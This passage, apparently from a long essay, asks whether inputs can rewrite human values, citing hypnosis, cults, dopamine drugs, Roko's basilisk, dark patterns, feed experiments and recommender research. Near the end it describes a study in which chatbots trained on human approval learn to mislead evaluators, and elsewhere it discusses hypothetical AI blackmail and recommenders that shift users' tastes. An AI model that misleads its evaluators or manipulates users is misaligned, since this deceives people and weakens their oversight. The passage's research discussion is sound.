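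The study had only a handful of people in each group, and because nearly everyone obeyed anyway, it couldn't have detected a small extra effect of hypnosis. It does show that obedience in a laboratory is not evidence that a person's will has been overridden. Hypnosis can change what people feel or remember, at least in those who respond strongly to it, and a hypnotist who lies about the situation can get someone to do harm by mistake, but neither effect amounts to making people act on values they don't have.

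### The Unification Church

In the 1970s many people in Europe and America came to believe that new religious movements had the irresistible technique that the CIA had failed to find. The main suspect was the Unification Church. Outsiders called its members Moonies, after its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and argue them out of their new beliefs.

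In *The making of a moonie*, the London sociologist Eileen Barker (1984) went to see how the Unification Church recruited people. Barker (2011) recalls that the church member who invited her was worried that a colleague's conference paper would rely on the media and one unhappy former member. The church recruited mainly through a weekend workshop. A review in The Spectator (1984) describes hosts who never left a guest alone and showered everyone with attention. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

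Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended such workshops in 1979. About 10% joined for more than a week, and about 4% were full-time members two years later. So about six in ten of those who joined had left within two years, although the church controlled much of their daily life while they were members.

Critics of the church replied that 4% is a remarkable result. They compared it with the rallies of the American preacher Billy Graham, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went back to their ordinary jobs. The critics have a point that the church was good at recruiting, since few weekends persuade one guest in 25 to give up a career. But the technique was not irresistible, because it failed on 96% of guests, even though they had agreed to come and were probably more open to the message than most people.

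We can't tell from Barker's figures how many of the 4% joined because of the flattery and how many because they found the beliefs convincing, since no comparison group got the teaching without the constant attention.

### A drug that changes what people want

Dopamine agonists can change people's motives much more directly. These drugs imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain uses in movement and reward. Doctors prescribe them mainly for Parkinson's disease. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) notes that they are also used for restless legs and certain hormonal disorders. In some patients they cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, a review, dates the first report of gambling in treated Parkinson's patients to 2000. The report was surprising because people with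 the disease tend to be cautious and punctual, with little interest in novelty.

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a cross-sectional study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. Among those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these compulsions, against 6.9% of the others. About 5% of all the patients had a gambling problem. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 4.2% had a gambling problem. All the compulsions were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had never taken them, and most were also more common than in people who had stopped.

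Surveys like these can't prove that the drugs cause the compulsions, because doctors don't prescribe the drugs at random. But people who take them for restless legs also develop compulsions, which makes it hard to blame Parkinson's disease itself, and the compulsions often fade when the dose is lowered. It's less clear whether this counts as a change in values. A man on the drug who gambles away his savings and is horrified probably still cares about his family as much as before, but now has a craving that competes with that care. The effect also isn't targeted, because nobody can choose whether a patient will gamble, shop or overeat.

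The drugs therefore show that a person's motives can shift a long way without any argument, but not that words or images could do the same. An agonist travels through the blood to dopamine receptors and keeps acting on them for hours, whatever the patient is looking at or thinking about. A picture can affect dopamine only through the brain's normal responses to what the person sees. Giving the drug is more like directly turning up some of a neural network's internal signals than like altering an image, and being able to turn up those signals doesn't show whether any image would produce them.

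Ordinary experience can also produce compulsive gambling. According to the same review, 0.9 to 2.5% of the general public gamble compulsively at some point in their lives. They usually develop the compulsion through repeated play for real money, and no one is known to have developed it from seeing a single picture of a roulette wheel.

### How far values move by themselves

Values also change when nobody is trying to change them, so any claim that an input has rewritten someone's values should be compared with this ordinary drift. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) covers two German studies, which followed a group of peace activists for 18 years and a sample of the general population for 26. The participants' values kept developing through adulthood, but more slowly than values do earlier in life. Young adults' values don't change very fast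 either. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes an eight-year study of 270 young adults that found "substantial stability", even though many people leave home, start work and marry during those years.

When adults' values do shift, the suspected causes are mostly major ones. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists wars, economic crises, the physical decline of old age, and life events such as becoming a parent or retiring.

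The panels measured people living ordinary lives, so they don't show that adult values are hard to attack, just as testing a classifier only on unaltered photographs doesn't show that it resists adversarial examples. Thought reform is better evidence because interrogators were actually searching for ways to change people, though they were humans working on one prisoner at a time.

### Life under permanent control

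The follow-up studies of Westerners share a weakness in that the control ended when the prisoners left China. Schein and colleagues also considered people who had to stay. They suggested that beliefs under such a system become "ritualised", meaning that people hold and express them mainly to get along with others and stop using them to make sense of the world. Such a person isn't exactly lying, because they may have no private alternative in mind. But they can follow a sudden change in the party line without much trouble, and may drop the whole ideology once it is no longer useful. This was a hypothesis, and it relies heavily on the accounts of observers and of people who had left, who may not have been typical.

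If they are right, total control of someone's surroundings can produce the approved opinions for as long as the control lasts, without making the person care about the cause for its own sake. The Westerners could confess within days, but their apparent conversion took years in a cell. It mostly faded within months of release, although Lifton found that the fear and guilt lasted much longer. Most of the Americans' Chinese cellmates seemed to be learning to talk like reformed people while taking care not to change their views, and the Americans suspected that these cellmates had understood the situation better than they had.

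## Ideas said to harm those who understand them: from fiction to Roko's basilisk

Chinese interrogators needed years of imprisonment to change what a few prisoners believed. Fiction writers have imagined people being harmed the moment they see a picture or understand a sentence. In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), scientists try to absorb an alien's knowledge and die of what SF Encyclopedia calls "sheer mental overload". In 2010 a post on the forum LessWrong turned a version of this idea into an argument about the real world and badly frightened a few readers.

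### The record that breaks its player

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tells a story about a Crab who boasts that his record player can reproduce any sound. His friend the Tortoise brings him a record titled "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1", whose sounds make the machine vibrate until it falls apart. The Crab buys a better machine, and the Tortoise makes a new record to break that one.

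The Crab can't win, because for any machine there is a sound that will shake it to pieces. If the machine can reproduce that sound, it destroys itself, and if it can't, it isn't perfect. Hofstadter uses the story to explain a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to take a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic and construct a sentence that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms proved it, they would prove something false, so they can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true. This is a diagonal argument, which uses a full description of a system to build an input that the system can't handle.

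It doesn't follow that every brain has a fatal record too, because the argument applies only to a system that is supposed to handle every input. A low-fidelity record player survives the Tortoise's records because it reproduces them too badly for them to do any damage. People are more like that player, since they skim, misunderstand and look away.

The failure may also be harmless. Someone asked "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" cannot truthfully answer yes or no. The question is therefore a diagonal input for a person, but it only makes them laugh or shrug.

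The argument also doesn't show that a harmful input would be short or easy to find. The Tortoise could make his records only because he knew how each machine was built, and the usual constructions put a description of the whole system into the input. A human brain has at least 100 trillion connections between neurons. A description with one byte per connection would take about 127,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. A short harmful input might still exist for some other reason, as flashing light does for people with photosensitive epilepsy, but the evidence for it would have to come from studying brains, not from logic alone.

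David Langford's short story "BLIT", which the magazine Interzone published in 1988, ignores these difficulties. A terrorist named Robbo spray-paints an image on walls, and people who see it die. Langford writes in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* that the painters wear distorting goggles to protect themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *BLIT (short story)*, the image "crashes" the mind by triggering thoughts that the mind is physically or logically incapable of thinking. Langford called such images basilisks, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. He told Lightspeed, a science fiction magazine, that he had been wondering about images that "the human optical software can't process". Even in the story, though, a basilisk only destroys minds and doesn't steer anyone towards new beliefs or values.

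### Roko's argument

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. Many readers of the forum thought that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity or save it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that a safe AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko argued that even an AI with this goal might do something terrible.

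Such an AI would prevent an enormous number of deaths. About 150,000 people die every day, so it would see each day's delay in building it as a disaster. It can't speed up its own creation after the fact, but people living before it exists can try to predict what it will do, and some of them may help more if they expect it to punish those who didn't. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks (dangers that could end humanity) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.

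Even on Roko's assumptions, punishing someone who had never heard of the threat would achieve nothing, because the threat couldn't have affected that person's behaviour. Someone who has understood the argument is a possible target, and Roko thought that people who worried about punishment might be even more likely to be punished. This is why the name "Roko's basilisk" stuck.

These people might be long dead by then, so in the usual version the AI punishes a detailed simulation of each of them. RationalWiki's critical article *Roko's basilisk* points out that this frightens only those who think a simulation of them would be them. Yudkowsky and some other LessWrong contributors held a view like this.

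Roko also offered a way out. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. A reader would therefore keep their side of the bargain by buying a ticket with the firm intention of donating any winnings to AI research.

Bensinger (2015) shows in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko wanted designers to change the proposed goal so that the AI couldn't use threats against people trying to reduce existential risk. Many later accounts wrongly present his post as an appeal for donations. When another commenter remarked that threats of torture would make people storm the institute with pitchforks, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

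### How a future machine could threaten anyone

A threat normally works because the person making it can communicate it. The AI Roko imagined doesn't exist yet and can't communicate a threat, so he relied on an unusual branch of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

The standard example is a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A reliable predictor offers you two boxes. A clear one holds $1,000. A closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box will average $990,000, and people who take both will average $11,000. Causal decision theory, the most widely held account among specialists, nevertheless recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed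 box. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, recommends taking only the closed box. On his view, you should choose as though you were determining the result of a calculation that the predictor has also carried out.

The same reasoning seems to make threats from the future possible. The Alignment Forum wiki article *Roko's basilisk* illustrates this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both reason in Yudkowsky's way. Alice lives before Bob but has an exact copy of his program. She reads in it that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. She now has a reason to leave the money, although Bob doesn't exist yet.

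But once Bob exists, punishing Alice can't bring him any money. A coin toss described in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) shows why he might do it anyway. God tosses a coin. On tails, He gives you $1 million if He can tell that you would have paid Him $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and He asks for the $5. Paying now gains you nothing. But someone designing an AI before the toss would want it to pay, because a machine that pays would gain about $500,000 on average and one that refuses would gain nothing. An AI built this way would carry out some commitments at a loss, even when it was too late to benefit from them, and the punishment Roko described would be one of these.

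### Why the threat fails

Whether a policy of punishing people pays off can be written in one line. Let V be the value to the AI of a person's help and c the cost of punishing that person. Let q₁ be the probability that the person helps if the AI really is the punishing kind, and q₀ the probability that they help if it isn't. Compared with never punishing, the policy is worth

V(q₁ − q₀) − c(1 − q₁)

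The first term is the extra help the policy brings in, and the second is the loss from carrying out the threat when the person refuses. If V is enormous, even a small gap between q₁ and q₀ would make the threat worthwhile, but if there is no gap, punishment is a waste.

Fear of the AI doesn't create a gap. Someone who is afraid may well donate, but they would be just as afraid if the AI that eventually gets built turns out to be merciful. Alice could tell the difference because she had Bob's program, whereas Roko's readers had only a few paragraphs about a machine that nobody had designed. An AI in this position would do best if people believed the threat and it never used any resources to punish them. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, adding that "literally nobody on Earth", including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose.

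A defender could reply that a clever enough person might work out what a rational AI would do without seeing its program. That is possible in principle, but the person would have to model a mind far beyond their own accurately enough to tell a real threat from a bluff, and no reader can do that.

People can also remove the AI's incentive to threaten them by refusing to give in. If the AI can predict that someone will ignore all such threats, it has nothing to gain by making them. The refusal doesn't have to be certain. Yudkowsky gives the example of two people dividing $10, where one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. If the other agrees slightly less than five times in six, the demand brings in slightly less on average than asking for a fair $5. But this is only a sketch of a solution. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki article, nobody has formally defined an arrangement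 in which blackmail never pays.

A further objection is that we can just as easily imagine other AIs. One might punish people who helped its rival, or people who helped to build any AI at all. This is also the usual reply to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because they risk hell if they don't. The reply is that some other god might punish people who believe for that reason. According to RationalWiki, Roko accepted in 2020 that this reply works against his argument.

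I think the objection that rival threats cancel out is weaker than the objections about the gap. The threats cancel exactly only if they are equally likely and equally bad, and an AI that favours its builders might be somewhat likelier than one that hates them. If the punishment is large enough, even a slight imbalance would seem to matter. The missing gap is a more basic problem because without the gap the AI has no reason to punish anyone.

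### The deletion

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments and deleted the post and its discussion within four hours. He then banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015. Many outsiders concluded that he and his readers believed the argument.

His first comment did give that impression. He wrote in capitals that thinking about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail was the only thing that could give them a motive. But in the same comment he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough detail, and he recommended ignoring all such blackmail. He also gave a more ordinary reason, that he didn't want the post to give people nightmares.

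In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He was shocked that Roko, who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had immediately published it. Yudkowsky was also afraid that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. This account fits the doubts in his original comment reasonably well, although he admitted that he had not made those doubts clear. He later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

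The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Instructions for making a nerve agent are an example. If Roko's argument is wrong, it doesn't meet this definition, but a false idea can still hurt someone who believes it. Bostrom also warned that often "the best response is no response", and the ban supports this, because it drew attention to the argument and removed the comments that explained what was wrong with it.

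### Who was frightened

The earliest report of distress comes from Roko, who wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, attributes this sentence to Yudkowsky, but he was only quoting it, so it isn't a second report. Yudkowsky wrote separately that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", without saying how many. Roko later wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed readers who wanted help.

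The best figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers. Of 1,606 people who answered a question about the basilisk, 142 (8.8%) had felt some anxiety about it, and another 189 (11.8%) had too but said they worried about everything. Most of the worry was brief. Of roughly 1,500 people who said how long their longest spell had lasted, 93 had worried for a day or more and 13 for a month or more. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) were especially likely to have worried.

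Respondents chose whether to take part, and some may have been joking, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The people most upset by the idea might also have avoided the survey. Still, respondents already knew the relevant decision theory and often took superintelligence seriously, and about four in five reported no anxiety. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) calls the idea absurd to a typical person, who has no reason to accept its premises.

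RationalWiki describes a few readers who remained severely distressed even though they were fairly sure that the argument was silly. For them, the idea does look like a cognitive exploit, because their fear no longer depended on reasons they accepted. A reader who found the argument convincing and donated money had only made a mistake in reasoning.

The most serious later case involves a group that journalists call the Zizians, after the blogger Ziz LaSota. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* cites a July 2025 New York Times report that quotes LaSota's blog. LaSota had come to believe that the penalty for continuing to try to save the world would be torture by an alliance of every unfriendly AI for as long as the universe lasted. This is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little.

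Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, says the group is implicated in at least six murders since 2022, while Kay (2026), in *Zizians*, links it to eight deaths. These are journalists' counts, not court findings. The violence would also be hard to blame on one idea. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) mentions timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism" alongside the basilisk, and many other people have read about the basilisk without forming violent groups. LaSota's blog is good evidence that one person came to hold a fear of this type, but it doesn't show what that person would have done without that fear.

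### Beliefs that do make people ill

Researchers have much better evidence about some other harmful ideas. Scrupulosity, a form of OCD, is probably the closest parallel to the basilisk. People with it are tormented by the thought that they may have sinned, and they confess or pray again and again without lasting relief. Ignatius of Loyola, who later founded the Jesuits, went through this in 1522. He kept confessing the same sins and thought about killing himself.

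Religious obsessions made up about 6% of patients' main obsessions in a large American study in the 1990s, while clinics in Egypt and Saudi Arabia have found religious obsessions in 50 to 60% of their patients with OCD. The comparison is rough because the studies counted differently. But OCD rates vary much less between countries, which suggests that religion often supplies the subject of the obsession without causing the disorder. The basilisk may likewise have given some anxious LessWrong readers a subject for their anxiety without causing it.

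Expecting harm can also produce physical symptoms in people with no such disorder. Doctors call this the nocebo effect, the opposite of the placebo effect. In 2007 Nicola Mondaini and colleagues in Italy reported a trial in which men took finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate. Among men whose doctors had warned them about sexual side effects, 43.6% reported such effects, against 15.3% of men who were not warned. Some of the difference may be because the warned men were more willing to report a problem.

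In a trial at Imperial College London, Frances Wood and colleagues measured the effect in 60 patients who had stopped taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, each patient spent four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four without tablets, in random order. They scored their symptoms each day from 0 to 100. The average was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin, so the increase on the placebo was about 90% of the increase on the statin. After the researchers showed patients their own results, half of them went back to taking statins. Learning how the effect worked evidently made it easier for these patients to live with, whereas the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even after it has been explained.

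Symptoms can also spread from person to person, as they may have done after the Pokémon broadcast. From about 2020, clinics in several countries saw a sudden rise in teenagers, mostly girls, with movements and outbursts that resembled Tourette syndrome. One London service that had seen four to six such cases a year began seeing three or four a week. In 2021 Kirsten Müller-Vahl and colleagues in Hanover described patients who repeated phrases used by a popular German YouTuber with Tourette's, including "flying sharks". Some recovered quickly once doctors told them they didn't have Tourette's.

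Here online videos shaped people's behaviour in surprising detail without giving them any argument. But the YouTuber had around two million subscribers, and only a tiny fraction of them became ill. Many patients in these clinics already had anxiety or depression, and the pandemic had disrupted their lives. The videos probably influenced which symptoms people developed more than who developed them. The patients also did not come to value shouting about sharks, and most wanted it to stop.

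### A version aimed at groups

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, imagined a weapon against whole communities in his short story "Sort by Controversial" (2018). Programmers at a small company train a neural network on posts from the discussion site Reddit and have it generate the most controversial statements it can. The results seem useless, because each statement looks either obviously true or obviously false. Then the programmers discover that they disagree about which, neither side can believe that the other is sincere, and the company collapses. The narrator later realises that some of the network's other statements match real disputes, such as the one over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court.

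The story appears in the *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, alongside real experiments on brains and human choices. Its premise is closer to an adversarial example than Roko's is, because an optimiser searches for the input and the statements look harmless to anyone who hasn't yet argued about them. Alexander's statements expose existing conflicts between people's values, or between the assumptions behind them, without changing those values, whereas a persuasive but wrong moral argument would move its readers in one direction.

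That also makes the story's strongest claim doubtful. The Kavanaugh dispute involved an accusation of sexual assault, a powerful court and two parties that had distrusted each other for years, and a sentence about it would have meant little to people outside that history. "The dress", the photograph that Henderson and colleagues mention, is a rare case of an image that split people almost instantly without any such background. When Rosa Lafer-Sousa and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people on its colours in 2015, 57% said blue and black and 30% said white and gold. People around the world argued about it for a few days, then most lost interest.

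## Dark patterns, feeds and chatbots tuned on people's responses, 2010 to 2026

In Scott Alexander's story, a neural network searches for sentences that set a community against itself. Real companies also run black-box searches on people, testing different versions to find whatever makes users buy, click or stay. Shops test web pages, social networks test the order of posts, and AI companies test a chatbot's replies.

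### One split test

Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter by the designer Harry Brignull, describes a split test the British government ran in 2013 on people who had just renewed their vehicle tax online. The last page thanked them and invited them to join the organ donor register. More than a million people each saw one of eight versions of the page. The plainest version led 2.3% of visitors to register, compared with 3.2% for a version that also asked whether they would have a transplant if they needed one.

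If the visitors were split evenly, about 125,000 people saw each version. With groups that large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.13 percentage points between two versions, so a gap of 0.9 points was almost certainly real.

The winning line gave people a reason that many would accept on inspection, namely that it's fair to give what you would take. But the test counted only registrations, so a misleading line could have won just as easily. Suppose a shop tries eight layouts for a page that offers a free trial. In one, a larger picture happens to push the line about a £10 monthly charge off the bottom of the screen. More people sign up because fewer of them see the price. The shop keeps that layout and now has an exploit that nobody designed. Brignull says businesses tend to adopt a winning design with little further discussion, whether or not users understand what they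 are agreeing to.

Something similar happened on a large short-video platform, although its staff were trying to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short clips in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that users who got the promotion used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a randomly chosen control group. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

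Luo and colleagues think many of these users had always liked celebrity videos but had seen few of them. When the clips gave them a chance to show it, the recommender, the program that chooses each user's videos, started serving more. On this reading, the platform accidentally found an existing taste rather than creating a new one, though that taste still kept people up at night.

### Dark patterns

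Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interface designs that steer users into choices they would not make if the options were presented plainly. He has since catalogued many types, including these:

| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Preselection | The option that suits the company is already ticked |
| Hidden costs | Fees appear only after the customer has spent time on the order |
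| Hard to cancel | Joining takes one click, and leaving takes a phone call |
| Trick wording | A double negative makes "yes" mean "no" |
| Confirmshaming | The button for refusing reads "No, I don't care about my family's safety" |
| Fake scarcity | A message claims that only two rooms are left |

Preselecting an option can strongly affect what people choose. Chile's consumer agency showed more than 70,000 people different cookie notices, and the share who rejected tracking was 86 percentage points higher when tracking was off by default. Many people probably didn't care either way and left the setting as it was.

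A decoy option is closer to an adversarial example, because it looks irrelevant. The psychologist Dan Ariely asked 100 students to choose between a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59 and a print and web subscription for $125, and 32 chose the combined subscription. Another 100 students could also choose print alone for $125. None did, but 84 chose print and web. The students weren't spending their own money, though, and hypothetical choices are easier to shift than real ones.

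Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran the best-known experiments with realistic stakes, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy and then told them, falsely, that they now had a data-protection plan that would start charging them after a free period. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, people could accept, which the screen recommended, or choose "other options". To decline, they had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft, which people could not skip until a timer ran out, and a confusing final question.

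Strahilevitz later presented the results to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022):

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Raising the price from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made little difference to how many people accepted the plan, so the design of the screens mattered much more than the price.

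Less educated people were more likely to give in, especially to the mild version. Education made no significant difference in the control group, so less educated people don't seem to have wanted the plan more to begin with. The aggressive version annoyed people, while the mild one mostly didn't. A company that tests for sales and watches for complaints might therefore settle on mild designs, where the gap between less and more educated customers is widest. Education may not help people notice these designs, since Linda Di Geronimo and colleagues found in 2020 that it was unrelated to the ability to spot dark patterns.

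In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles worked best, while messages telling people to act now had no detectable effect. The most effective designs kept people from understanding the choice or carrying it out. They change what a person does on one occasion, but someone who signs up because a double negative confused them hasn't come to care about identity theft.

### What the law forbids

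The US has no general federal law against dark patterns, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats many of them as unfair or deceptive business practices. Its largest case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. According to the FTC, Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Customers have also sued companies, and Deceptive Design mentions a $56 million settlement with the weight-loss app Noom.

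The European Union is stricter, and since February 2024 its Digital Services Act has banned online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that seemed to show a verified account. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations also broke the Act, because the company had not dealt properly with the risk of compulsive use.

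Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that merely flatters people into longer conversations. But according to the Commission's guidelines, it can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example if a system learned to manipulate people from their feedback.

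### What happens when researchers change the feed

A social media feed searches for what people respond to much faster than a split test does. The ranking program orders the available posts by how likely a particular person is to watch, click or reply, then uses the person's response to adjust its next prediction. Researchers test whether this changes what people think or feel by altering the feed for some users but not others.

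Facebook ran an early experiment of this kind in January 2012 without asking its users. For a week, it hid some positive or negative posts from some of the 689,003 people in the study. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand words.

Later experiments asked for consent and measured attitudes directly. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook and Instagram to give some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But the researchers found no significant change in users' political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

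That null result doesn't rule out a political effect of ranking, because these people had already spent years with the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. For example, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect.

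The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with life. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. Caution is also needed because only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may not react to the algorithm as other users would.

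People's dislike of the other party does change when researchers rerank feeds to target it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds for about a week. This changed feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five gentler rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, these narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees and reduced an overall index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. These effects are tiny for any one person, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year. Wellbeing and empathy for the other side did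 not change.

Leaving a platform altogether seems to do slightly more for wellbeing. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' self-reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations.

All these experiments could underestimate what feeds do to a society. They last for months at most, and they change one person's feed while friends, journalists and politicians go on using the ordinary one, so they can't show how people with different feeds would influence one another. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on this kind of feedback, in which audiences became more polarised and read more extreme material when the ranking was personalised and rewarded engagement. Still, if feeds could rewrite an individual's values within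 a few months, these trials should have picked up some sign of it, and they found only modest shifts in opinion.

### Recommenders that could change what people like

The feeds in these experiments are mostly designed to predict what a person will respond to now. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why, in theory, planning further ahead could lead a system to change the person. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who have them watch for longer. A recommender that maximises engagement over months can therefore increase it by moving users towards those tastes.

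Suppose a man watches woodworking videos for 6 minutes a day. If the platform showed him football instead, he would watch for only 4 minutes a day for the first 30 days, but he would then be a football fan who watched for 10. Football would be behind after 30 days, by 120 minutes to 180, but would draw level at 270 minutes on day 45 and be ahead by 3,470 minutes to 2,190 after a year. A system that maximises each day's viewing would keep showing him woodworking, but one that maximises total viewing over a year would turn him into a football fan, even though nobody programmed it to change anyone's tastes.

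Carroll and colleagues represent a person's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, u, and an item of content as another list, x. The item's value to that person is u·x, the sum of the products of the matching numbers. In their simulations, a recommender trained to plan ahead drove users' tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree.

Tastes also change for good reasons, so a rule against all change would be silly. Carroll and colleagues instead compare each user with a version of the same user who has seen randomly chosen content. They take the items that the user picked from the recommender and add up

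u(with the recommender)·x − u(with random content)·x

A large total means the person enjoys these items much more than they would have without the recommender's influence. This is a warning sign rather than proof of manipulation, because a good teacher would also produce a large total. When Carroll and colleagues penalised the recommender for large totals, it stopped manipulating the simulated users but still kept them engaged.

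The simulated users followed a model of taste change taken from earlier work, so the results depend on whether real people change in that way. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and the later field experiments don't settle it. Researchers can't easily tell from click records whether the system created a taste or uncovered it, as the sleep campaign shows. A proper test would give some people random content for months, then offer everyone the same free choice and see whether the two groups' tastes had diverged. Even a positive result would only show a change in people's tastes for kinds of content. The man in the example could become a football fan without caring any less about his children or his politics.

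### Chatbots trained on approval

A feed can only rearrange what others have posted, whereas a chatbot can write something new for each user. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said that a "dead stupid" ranking algorithm could already keep him scrolling through Twitter for two hours. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video and text generated for his own brain. His fear is speculative, but AI companies do train chatbots on human approval.

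Engineers usually tune chatbots on people's responses through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which acts as a surrogate for the human raters. If the reward model has a weakness that people share, this training can find answers that exploit it, and those answers will also work on people.

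Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

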